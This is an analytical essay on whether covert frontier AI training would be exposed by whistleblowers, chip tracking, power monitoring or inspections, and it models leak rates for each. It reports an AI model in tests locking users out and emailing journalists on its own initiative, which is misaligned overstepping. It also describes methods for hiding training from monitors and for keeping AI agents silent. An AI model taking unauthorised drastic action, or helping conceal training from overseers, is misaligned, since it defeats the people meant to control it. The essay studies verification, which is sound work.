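The wording of a promise affects how many people would know it had been broken. If a developer promises not to start any pretraining run above a certain size before January, every engineer who can see a run's size and start date knows enough to expose a violation. If the developer instead promises to "pause frontier development", only people who know what a run is for can be sure that it breaks the promise.

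The table gives rough headcounts for a company of about 5,000 people that secretly does one large pretraining run. In the low case, AI agents do most of the technical work and managers tell as few people as possible. In the middle case, people do the usual jobs but managers restrict who knows. In the high case, the company runs the project much like any other. The author lists and staff totals limit what is plausible, but the division into groups is guesswork.

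| Group | See some activity | Know it breaks the promise: low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, directors and their aides | 30 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Researchers and engineers on the run | 300 | 20 | 150 | 300 |
| Other research staff | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 800 |
| Infrastructure engineers | 250 | 5 | 50 | 200 |
| Security, finance and legal staff | 200 | 5 | 25 | 120 |
| Data-centre, chip and power suppliers | 2,000 | 0 | 10 | 50 |
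| Total | 3,780 | 35 | 300 | 1,500 |

The numbers for suppliers are low because a company can cheat with chips it already has. It doesn't need to place unusual orders if it can take computing power from other work, as OpenAI's researchers did openly in August. The largest uncertainty is in the number of other research staff, which is 800 in the high case. They would include people who test the new model or use it in their own work, and a company could keep the secret from most of them by leaving the model unused for a while.

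### Fewer people and more agents

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, already do much of the work that used to require an engineer. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published on November 18. In October, its agents finished without help an estimated 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

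Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, which means running a finished model. That pattern suits a covert project. Somebody has to watch a training run day and night, and each person on the rota is an insider, so using agents for the checks could reduce the number of people who know. A model with only a few users also needs less of the inference work that agents do badly.

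OpenAI still needs people for the harder work. According to its September report, a person stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. People also set research priorities and decide whether to scale up a system. Researchers interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' judgement, although they said agents had helped produce key ideas for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

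In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team in exchange for three months' access to frontier agents. Taken literally, that would cut the 150 researchers in the middle case to 90. But the trade was hypothetical, and nobody has reported trying it.

Faster research would also give insiders less time to talk. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly double the earlier pace. A project that needs 40% fewer people for half as long takes 70% fewer person-years.

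Agents may also reduce gossip, because an engineer who asks an agent for help doesn't have to tell a colleague what she is working on. At OpenAI, engineers now post fewer questions in one of the main channels for technical help, and one team has stopped holding sessions where researchers could bring their problems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls casual conversation a major way for technical secrets to escape.

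The forum essay *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* goes much further, arguing that a very small group of scientists could direct thousands of AI workers through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that they overtake people in nearly everything. The company would replace much of its research staff, especially junior staff, and move them to other teams to avoid a noticeable wave of departures. It would separate the remaining teams and give employees AI assistants with access to secrets that the employees could not see. Other AI systems would monitor everyone's computer use and identify likely whistleblowers so that managers could keep them off the project.

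To explain why AI makes this secrecy easy, the essay describes an imaginary secret weapons laboratory in North Korea whose staff can never leave, face constant interrogation and have every note read. Few good researchers would work well under such conditions, but AI workers can easily be confined, questioned and made to forget.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) makes a similar argument about political power. Even dictators need soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse to help. Sufficiently advanced AI could replace them. It could also develop weapons for a small group without human workers who might blow the whistle. Forethought was writing about systems far more capable than those of early 2025.

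The essay considers a secret intelligence explosion somewhat unlikely. It acknowledges that data centres are hard to hide, that foreign spies might find out, and that companies raise money more easily when investors can see their products. One reviewer doubted that a company would override its employees' wishes or change its habits so quickly. The plan also turns engineers moved off pretraining into semi-insiders, who know what a training run requires and may wonder who is using all the chips.

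So far automation hasn't made AI companies small. Anthropic grew to thousands of employees while Claude took over more of the research. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter there now produces more than 85% of their AI output with the company's coding agent, Codex. These support staff still have their jobs, so the low case requires a company to deliberately exclude people.

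A state could probably make that decision more easily than a company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the strictest protection for AI secrets involves isolated buildings, government-style vetting and limits on researchers' travel, and may need official help. Such protection is meant to stop theft, but it would also leave fewer potential whistleblowers. The same is true of the proposal in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that companies give staff access to their most advanced internal systems only as needed. To balance this, the paper proposes requiring companies to tell selected government agencies what those systems can do, so people outside the company would have some of the knowledge.

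### Whether AI agents count as insiders

An AI agent that manages a training run may have read the code, the schedule and the company's public promise, so it could know as much as any engineer. It adds to the risk of exposure if it would report what it knew and could reach someone to tell.

Some models have reported wrongdoing in tests. According to Anthropic's 2025 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4, the model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out or emailing journalists and the police, when it found evidence of serious wrongdoing, had access to a computer's command line and had instructions to take the initiative. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in various staged cases of misconduct. The rate of reporting varied widely between families of models. Agents reported more often when their instructions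 encouraged them to act morally, and less often when they had a complex task or a detailed procedure to follow. An agent on a covert training run would have both.

A developer can also change this behaviour. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asked the model to more or less rule out unauthorised whistleblowing for now, because the company didn't yet trust Claude's judgement. A developer with something to hide could likewise train a model to stay silent, or choose the model least likely to report.

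Large numbers of AI agents offer less protection against covert training than large numbers of people. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of deciding that covert training should be reported. If a thousand copies decided independently, at least one would almost certainly report it, but if all copies reach the same decision, the chance of a report is still 1%. Real copies fall between these cases. They read different documents and their answers contain some randomness, but they share their training and will tend to decide alike, as insiders do when they have a common reason to keep quiet.

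A company can test in advance whether a model would report covert training, which it can't readily do with a human employee. If it stages the situation 3,000 times and no copy reports it, the chance of a report per task is probably below one in a thousand. There could still be as many as a hundred reports over 100,000 tasks. But a report must get past whatever monitoring the company uses, and agents on a closed network may be unable to contact anyone outside.

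Agents may be more likely to expose a project by accident. In the summer of 2026, one of OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during an internal test of its hacking ability. The victim of such a break-in has good reason to investigate and may discover an unannounced model. For deliberate leaks, it seems reasonable to count all copies of one model as at most one extra insider, whose leak rate the developer largely controls.

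### What has leaked from AI companies

AI companies have been poor at keeping some kinds of secret. *Anonymous Sources*, by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, tracks 30 selected anonymous disclosures between March 2025 and February 2026, 16 of them about safety. AIWI counts more anonymous disclosures in that year than named whistleblowers in nearly a decade.

Reporters often had several sources. Eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. More than 30 current and former workers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told Business Insider that users were asking its chatbot Grok for sexual material involving children. But a single source could be enough if a document supported the story. An anonymous Meta employee was the source for a story about a 200-page policy that let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children.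 Meta confirmed that the document was real and revised it.

If the companies involved had 20,000 AI staff, which is a guess, 30 disclosures a year would be an annual leak rate of 0.15% per employee. That is more than 300 times Grimes's value, but like the rate from leak referrals, it covers every secret those employees knew. AIWI also selected its cases, so there were presumably more disclosures than it included, but some of the sources were government officials rather than AI staff.

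Only a few of the stories allow an estimate of the delay between an event and its publication. In the most recent example, the Financial Times reported on August 15, 2026 that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. *OpenAI内部动荡加剧*, by 龙, summarises the report in Chinese. The other cases in the table come from AIWI.

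| What happened | When | Reported | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI dissolves its preparedness team | End of July 2026 | August 2026 | About two weeks at most |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, completes no deals in its first six months | January to July 2025 | July 2025 | Up to six months |
| xAI has only two or three safety staff | Most of 2025 | February 2026 | Between a month and a year or so |
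| xAI sends the authorities no reports of child abuse material | 2024 | September 2025 | 9 to 21 months |

The reorganisation came out fastest, as one would expect when everyone on the team learned of it at once and had colleagues to tell. Facts about what a company had failed to do took longer, and some details of OpenAI's leadership dispute took longer still. Executives had collected dozens of examples of Sam Altman's alleged lies before the board briefly removed him as chief executive in November 2023, and the Wall Street Journal described them in March 2025. Like Grimes's cases, these are all secrets that leaked.

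### Why a concealed violation could be different

Many of these leaks concerned things that hundreds of people knew and could discuss at little risk. In the low case, a covert training run would have 35 insiders, chosen partly for their discretion. A reporter who wanted eight sources would need nearly a quarter of them to talk.

Outsiders also had clues in several of AIWI's cases. Anyone could see what Grok was posting, and Stargate had promised data centres that failed to appear, so reporters knew what to ask about. People on both sides of a dispute may also talk, as happened when the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to loosen its limits on military use. Covert training might leave no visible sign, and there might be no group inside the company that would gain from publicity.

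The insiders would have more to lose. OpenAI's British arm had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost about £2.3 million each, mostly in salaries and share awards, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). Schmolke and Utikal's players rarely reported misconduct they had gained from unless they had an incentive to do so.

Companies are also getting better at finding leakers. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security staff built a version of ChatGPT that could read internal messages and documents. They gave it news stories, and it identified which employees had had access to the leaked information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI dismissed safety researchers in October 2026 for an alleged breach of trust, and that the researchers said the dismissals would make others afraid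 to raise concerns.

A leaker would also need proof. The essay on secret intelligence explosions points out that a researcher who posted online that one had begun would sound like the many people who exaggerate AI's abilities. A commenter suggested that a company could make real leaks even harder to believe by spreading false ones, and recommended that whistleblowers take logs, model outputs or internal correspondence. A broken promise is easier to prove than an intelligence explosion, because a single dated record of a forbidden training run might be enough.

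Some differences would make a violation more likely to leak than an ordinary secret. An employee who wouldn't risk her job over a delayed product might risk it over a broken safety promise, and the law in California and Connecticut would protect some of those who reported it to the authorities. Employees may also have new people to tell. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting assessors from four outside organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, work on its premises, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for their discussions with employees. Instead of having to find a journalist, an engineer could speak to an outsider who understood the evidence. A company that meant to cheat would try to keep the assessors away from the project, but if it refused them access to a large block of its chips, it would have to explain why.

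## Estimates of whether covert AI training would be exposed

The chance that a six-month training run involving 300 people would be exposed depends almost entirely on the leak rate, which is each person's chance of exposing the run in a year. The chance of exposure is 0.06% at the lowest rate Grimes derived from exposed conspiracies, 3.6% at his highest, and 78% at a rate of 1%.

The table applies the simplest formula, exp(−pNt), to a six-month training run with three different headcounts. The smallest headcount is close to the guess for a company that leaves most of the work to AI agents, and the largest is twice the guess for a company that barely restricts who knows about the run.

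| Leak rate per insider per year | 30 insiders | 300 insiders | 3,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.09 in a million (Grimes's lowest) | 0.006% | 0.06% | 0.6% |
| 245 in a million (his highest) | 0.4% | 3.6% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 14% | 78% |
| 1% | 14% | 78% | over 99.9% |

A leak rate that would expose a huge hoax can leave a small, short project almost certain to stay secret. If all 411,000 people at NASA had known that the moon landings were fake, Grimes's lowest rate gives a 57% chance of exposure within six months. For 300 people hiding a training run for six months, the same rate gives a chance more than 900 times smaller. Grimes's argument against the moon hoax is therefore no reason to think that covert training would be exposed.

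The training run would have an even chance of exposure within six months if each of the 300 insiders had a leak rate of about 0.46% a year, which is 1,100 times Grimes's lowest value and 19 times his highest. The chance of exposure over the same period would be 53% at the rough leak rate of 0.5% for cartels and 20% at the guess of 0.15% for AI company staff. Both rates are probably too high for the training run, since cartel members can escape punishment by confessing and the figure for AI staff covers every secret they know.

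### When nobody knows the leak rate

Some projects keep secrets much better than others, and the frailty model allows for this. With k = 0.5, which assumes very large differences between projects, the chance of exposure for 300 insiders at a 1% average leak rate falls from 78% to 50%. At Grimes's highest rate, it falls only from 3.6% to 3.5%. Frailty substantially lowers the chance of exposure only when leaks are likely, because it concentrates many of the expected leaks in projects that a single leak would have exposed anyway.

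Differences between projects change the estimate most when the simple formula makes exposure nearly certain. With 3,000 insiders at a 1% leak rate, the simple formula gives the secret about three chances in ten million of lasting six months. Allowing for differences between projects, with k = 0.5, raises that chance to 18%. If training projects differed as little as the cartels that Harrington and Wei studied, the simple formula would be nearly right. For 300 insiders at 1%, the chance of exposure within six months would then be 76%.

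An observer also has to allow for uncertainty about the average leak rate. Suppose she thinks that Grimes's lowest rate, his highest rate and 1% are equally likely for a project with 300 insiders. She would then estimate a 27% chance that the project is exposed in the first six months, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is 1%. If nothing comes out in that time, the 1% rate becomes less likely, and her estimate for the next six months falls below 10%.

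### What silence is worth

Bayes' rule turns these chances into a judgement about the developer. Let d be the chance that cheating would have come out by now. If honest developers never face a believable accusation, silence changes the odds of cheating as follows:

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − d)

Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability that the developer is cheating. If 3,000 insiders would have known and each leaks at Grimes's highest rate, the chance of a leak within six months (d) is 31%. Six months of silence then lowers the probability of cheating only to 7%.

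| Project that the observer has in mind | Chance it would have come out | Probability of cheating after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 300 insiders, Grimes's lowest rate | 0.06% | 10% |
| 300 insiders, his highest rate | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| 3,000 insiders, his highest rate | 31% | 7.1% |
| 300 insiders, 1% | 78% | 2.4% |

For the absence of exposure to lower the probability of cheating from 10% to 1%, cheating would need a 91% chance of being exposed. With 300 insiders over six months, that requires a leak rate of 1.6% per insider per year.

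Silence doesn't bring people who started far apart into agreement, either. The same evidence that lowered the first observer's estimate from 10% to 7% would lower a 50% estimate to 41%.

The observer doesn't know how many insiders a covert project would have, and the developer can choose the number. Suppose the observer assigns a 5% probability to a project with 30 insiders and 5% to one with 3,000, where each insider has a 1% chance of leaking per year. Six months of silence practically rules out the larger project but lowers the probability of the smaller one only to 4.6%. Silence from a big company is therefore good evidence that it isn't running a large, loosely held secret project, but a careful cheater would have avoided that kind of project anyway.

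### Leaks that come too late

These figures count a leak on the last day of the run as a success, but by then the model is nearly finished. Outsiders also need time to check a story, and a regulator or foreign government needs more time to act on it. If checking and acting take three months in total, only leaks in the first half of a six-month run can stop it. For 300 insiders at 1%, the chance of stopping the run is then 53%, compared with a 78% chance of a leak before it ends. If they take five months, the chance of stopping it is 22%.

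If leaks take more than six weeks to reach the press, none can expose covert training before a six-week pause ends. Some of the AI company stories that AIWI tracked took many months to get there.

The risk of a late leak can still deter cheating if exposure is damaging whenever it happens. Insiders don't forget what they did, and they may have less to lose once they have left the company. If all 300 remember for ten years, the chance of eventual exposure at Grimes's highest rate is 52%, compared with 3.6% during the run itself. An executive worried about her reputation would care about the ten-year risk, but only exposure during the run can help a government prevent the model from existing.

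### Hidden chips in AI 2040

The most detailed published treatment of covert AI projects is a supplement to AI 2040: Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, released the scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation to governments. Because each country in the scenario expects the other to cheat, the supplement examines how much a covert project could achieve.

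*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains the estimate, though Alexander isn't a neutral reviewer because he contributed some of the scenario's text. The two governments begin with the largest data centres, which are the size of small cities and hard to hide. They trace other chips through the customer records of designers such as Nvidia and manufacturers such as TSMC. The group estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. In the worst case, China has hidden the remaining 1.5% and is using them all to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The group calculates that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

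The argument works even if nobody leaks the secret, because it relies on limiting the covert project's supply of chips so that the open projects stay ahead for long enough. Rodriguez and Cox give much the same reasoning in their summary of an interview with Kokotajlo. They say that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that a project running on smuggled chips couldn't keep up.

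A shortage of chips would also make the project take longer, giving insiders more time to leak. If 300 people worked on it in secret for ten years, the total would be 3,000 person-years, twenty times as many as in the six-month run. The chance of exposure would be 1.2% at Grimes's lowest leak rate, 52% at his highest and nearly 100% at a rate of 1%. So a leak rate that would be very unlikely to expose a short violation by a company could plausibly expose a long one by a state. However, states can punish leakers far more harshly than companies can, so a leak rate from an American laboratory may not apply to them.

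The AI Futures Project has doubts about its own estimate. A reader of its announcement proposed destroying the factories that make advanced chips, which would leave much less computing power for anyone to misuse. One of the scenario's authors replied that 100,000 hidden chips would confer little advantage under Plan A, because the open projects would have so many more. Without new chips, though, the hidden project might improve its algorithms for years while no one else advanced, and 100,000 chips might then be enough. The group has modelled such situations, but the author didn't think the answer was obvious.

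The same reader was less worried about covert projects. He thought it more than 70% likely that espionage would uncover one and that other countries would then bomb it. As he understood it, most AI chips also fail after about five years, so a decade-long project would need replacements. He doubted that either government would try, since both would sign such an agreement only if they feared AI. Another commenter replied that fear would make the two governments agree on a lower limit, and that each could still gain an advantage by secretly exceeding it.

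The reader's 70% is a personal judgement with no calculation behind it. If all the spies' information came from insiders, a project with 300 insiders would need a leak rate of about 0.04% per person a year to reach 70% over a decade. That is less than twice Grimes's highest value, and well below the rate at which people who understood the bomb leaked atomic secrets to the Soviets. Reaching 70% in six months would take a rate of 0.8% a year. The estimate is therefore reasonable for a ten-year project and hard to justify for a six-month one.

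*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the scenario, disputes what would happen after somebody raises the alarm, but not the estimate of hidden chips. In the discussion below the essay, its author compares AI with nuclear weapons. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect it. A dangerous advance in AI gives no such signal, so governments would have to wait for a panel of experts who often disagree. This is a good objection to any model in which one leak is enough, because an insider could prove that a training run exists and still fail to persuade another government that it is dangerous enough to act on.

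### How large a hidden cluster could be

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) ask how small a group of chips can be before inspectors can no longer find it. They measure size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. They conclude that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents is still mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it, because it draws about ten megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its size. In one test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every site above ten megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

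Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can fully rule out that a government could hide a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They use production records to estimate the maximum size. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and much of the remainder is probably traceable too, which leaves about a million chips unaccounted for. A hidden cluster can't be much bigger than that, and would be that big only if one owner had nearly all of those chips.

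Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't mean knowing where it is. The same researchers have traced only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, though they looked only for large sites.

Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more pessimistic about searching for buildings. They think a state that already had the chips could probably hide them in clusters of 5,000. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about six megawatts, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than ten, so power use alone would not identify it. The amount of work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year, which makes a given amount of computing harder to spot. They conclude that inspectors should track chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres.

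Chip smuggling shows how much tracking can miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, which would be less than half of that. If each of the world's 20.2 million chips is counted as one H100, the median is about 3% of the world total, twice the share that the AI Futures Project assumes would stay hidden.

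The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Futures Project. The smugglers only had to get past American officials, and many of the chips may now be in data centres that Chinese officials know well. Under a treaty, both governments would have to open their records, though the most important records would belong to the government suspected of cheating.

### What treaty designers expect of whistleblowers

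Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for monitoring international agreements on AI. Five include protection for whistleblowers, four include human intelligence or interviews with staff, and two would track where AI researchers work. The draft treaty with the lowest limits includes all three, and would monitor any cluster with as much computing power as 16 H100s.

Whistleblowers are least useful for detecting small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that smaller sites employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. If five people ran a small cluster for a year and each had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of exposure would be about 5%. Better algorithms and hardware keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, and AI agents may reduce the number of people needed. A treaty that relies on insiders today could therefore lose much of that protection even if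 each insider remained just as likely to leak.

Koopmanschap and Barten give numbers for chips, buildings and power, but not for the chance that an insider will speak out. They say only that whistleblower programmes can complement other methods. Baker et al. and Scher rely on arguments about group size and incentives, so all of these proposals still lack the leak rate they need.

In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, the larger reward nearly tripled the share of insiders willing to report. If a reward tripled the leak rate of 300 insiders, the chance of exposure within six months would rise from 3.6% to 10% at Grimes's highest rate, and from 14% to 36% at a rate of 0.1% per person per year. Either increase would be worthwhile, but the absence of a leak would still not be convincing evidence that no covert training was taking place.

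### Adding power meters, chip records and spies

For data centres that inspectors already know about, monitoring equipment may be much better than employees at revealing covert training. During a typical large training run, thousands of chips repeatedly calculate together and exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote a program that follows this rhythm even when its tempo drifts. They tested it on simulated power readings from operators who claimed to be running finished models rather than training new ones.

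With a meter that took at least two readings a second, the program caught at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them. It wrongly flagged 1% of honest operators. An observer who initially put the chance of covert training at 10% could lower her estimate to about 0.4% if the program raised no alarm. If she relied instead on 3,000 insiders leaking nothing for six months, she could lower it only to 7%, even assuming Grimes's highest leak rate.

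Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways an operator might disguise training. Only one defeated the program, and its strongest form hid up to 73% of five-minute samples. Over a whole day, the program still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing power for the same result. On a fixed number of chips, that would stretch a six-month run to between 12 and 22 months. The longer run would give insiders more time to talk, so at Grimes's highest rate, the chance that one of 300 insiders exposes it would rise from 3.6% to between 7% and 13%.

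These results come from simulations, and a meter can monitor only the site it is attached to. A company that has made a voluntary promise may have no outside meters, so insiders and any assessors it has invited would have to expose covert training. A state bound by a treaty would have meters at its declared sites, so if it wanted to cheat, it would use undeclared sites, where inspectors depend on chip records, satellites, electricity bills, spies and whistleblowers.

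The chances that each method will miss a covert project can be multiplied together only if the methods fail independently. If chip records, power monitoring, intelligence agencies and insiders each had a 50% chance of missing a project, multiplying would give about a 6% chance that all four miss it. But this assumes that a project that has escaped three methods is no more likely than any other to escape the fourth, which is the same mistake as treating insiders as independent.

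The same features tend to defeat several detection methods at once. A small site uses less power, is harder to see from above and employs fewer people. A government that controls the police may also control the electricity company and the customs records. Some methods also overlap, because a spy agency's source may be an engineer who would otherwise have called a whistleblower hotline.

Suppose instead that half of all covert projects are conspicuous and half are well guarded. Each method misses 20% of the conspicuous ones and 80% of the well-guarded ones, so it still misses 50% on average.

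| Type of project | Missed by each method | Missed by all four |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 20% | 0.2% |
| Well guarded | 80% | 41% |
| Average of the two | 50% | 21% |
| Multiplying the averages | 50% | 6% |

The true chance of missing a project is more than three times the figure obtained by multiplying the four methods' miss rates. If all four find nothing, a 10% suspicion should fall to 2.2%, not the 0.7% that multiplication gives. A fifth method of the same kind would reduce the remaining risk by about 20%, rather than the 50% calculated by multiplication, since almost every project that had escaped the other four would be well guarded.

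If inspectors know only that each method misses half of all projects, and not how the misses are related, the chance that all four miss a project could be anything from zero to 50%. It can't be higher because four methods together miss no more than the best one alone. To claim that the chance is below 50%, inspectors would have to estimate how often spies find projects that chip records missed, and how often insiders expose projects that both missed. These rates are harder to estimate than each method's overall miss rate.

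Links between methods can also help inspectors. After an Iranian opposition group drew attention to Natanz, analysts knew where to point a satellite, and their pictures made the claim more believable. Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, in which one party can demand to see a suspicious site. An engineer would then only need to know where to send the inspectors, who could collect the proof. Suppose each of 300 insiders has a 1% chance of speaking up in a year, but outsiders believe only one report in ten. The chance of exposure in six months would be 14%. If inspections confirmed half of the reports, the chance would rise to 53% at the same rate of reporting.
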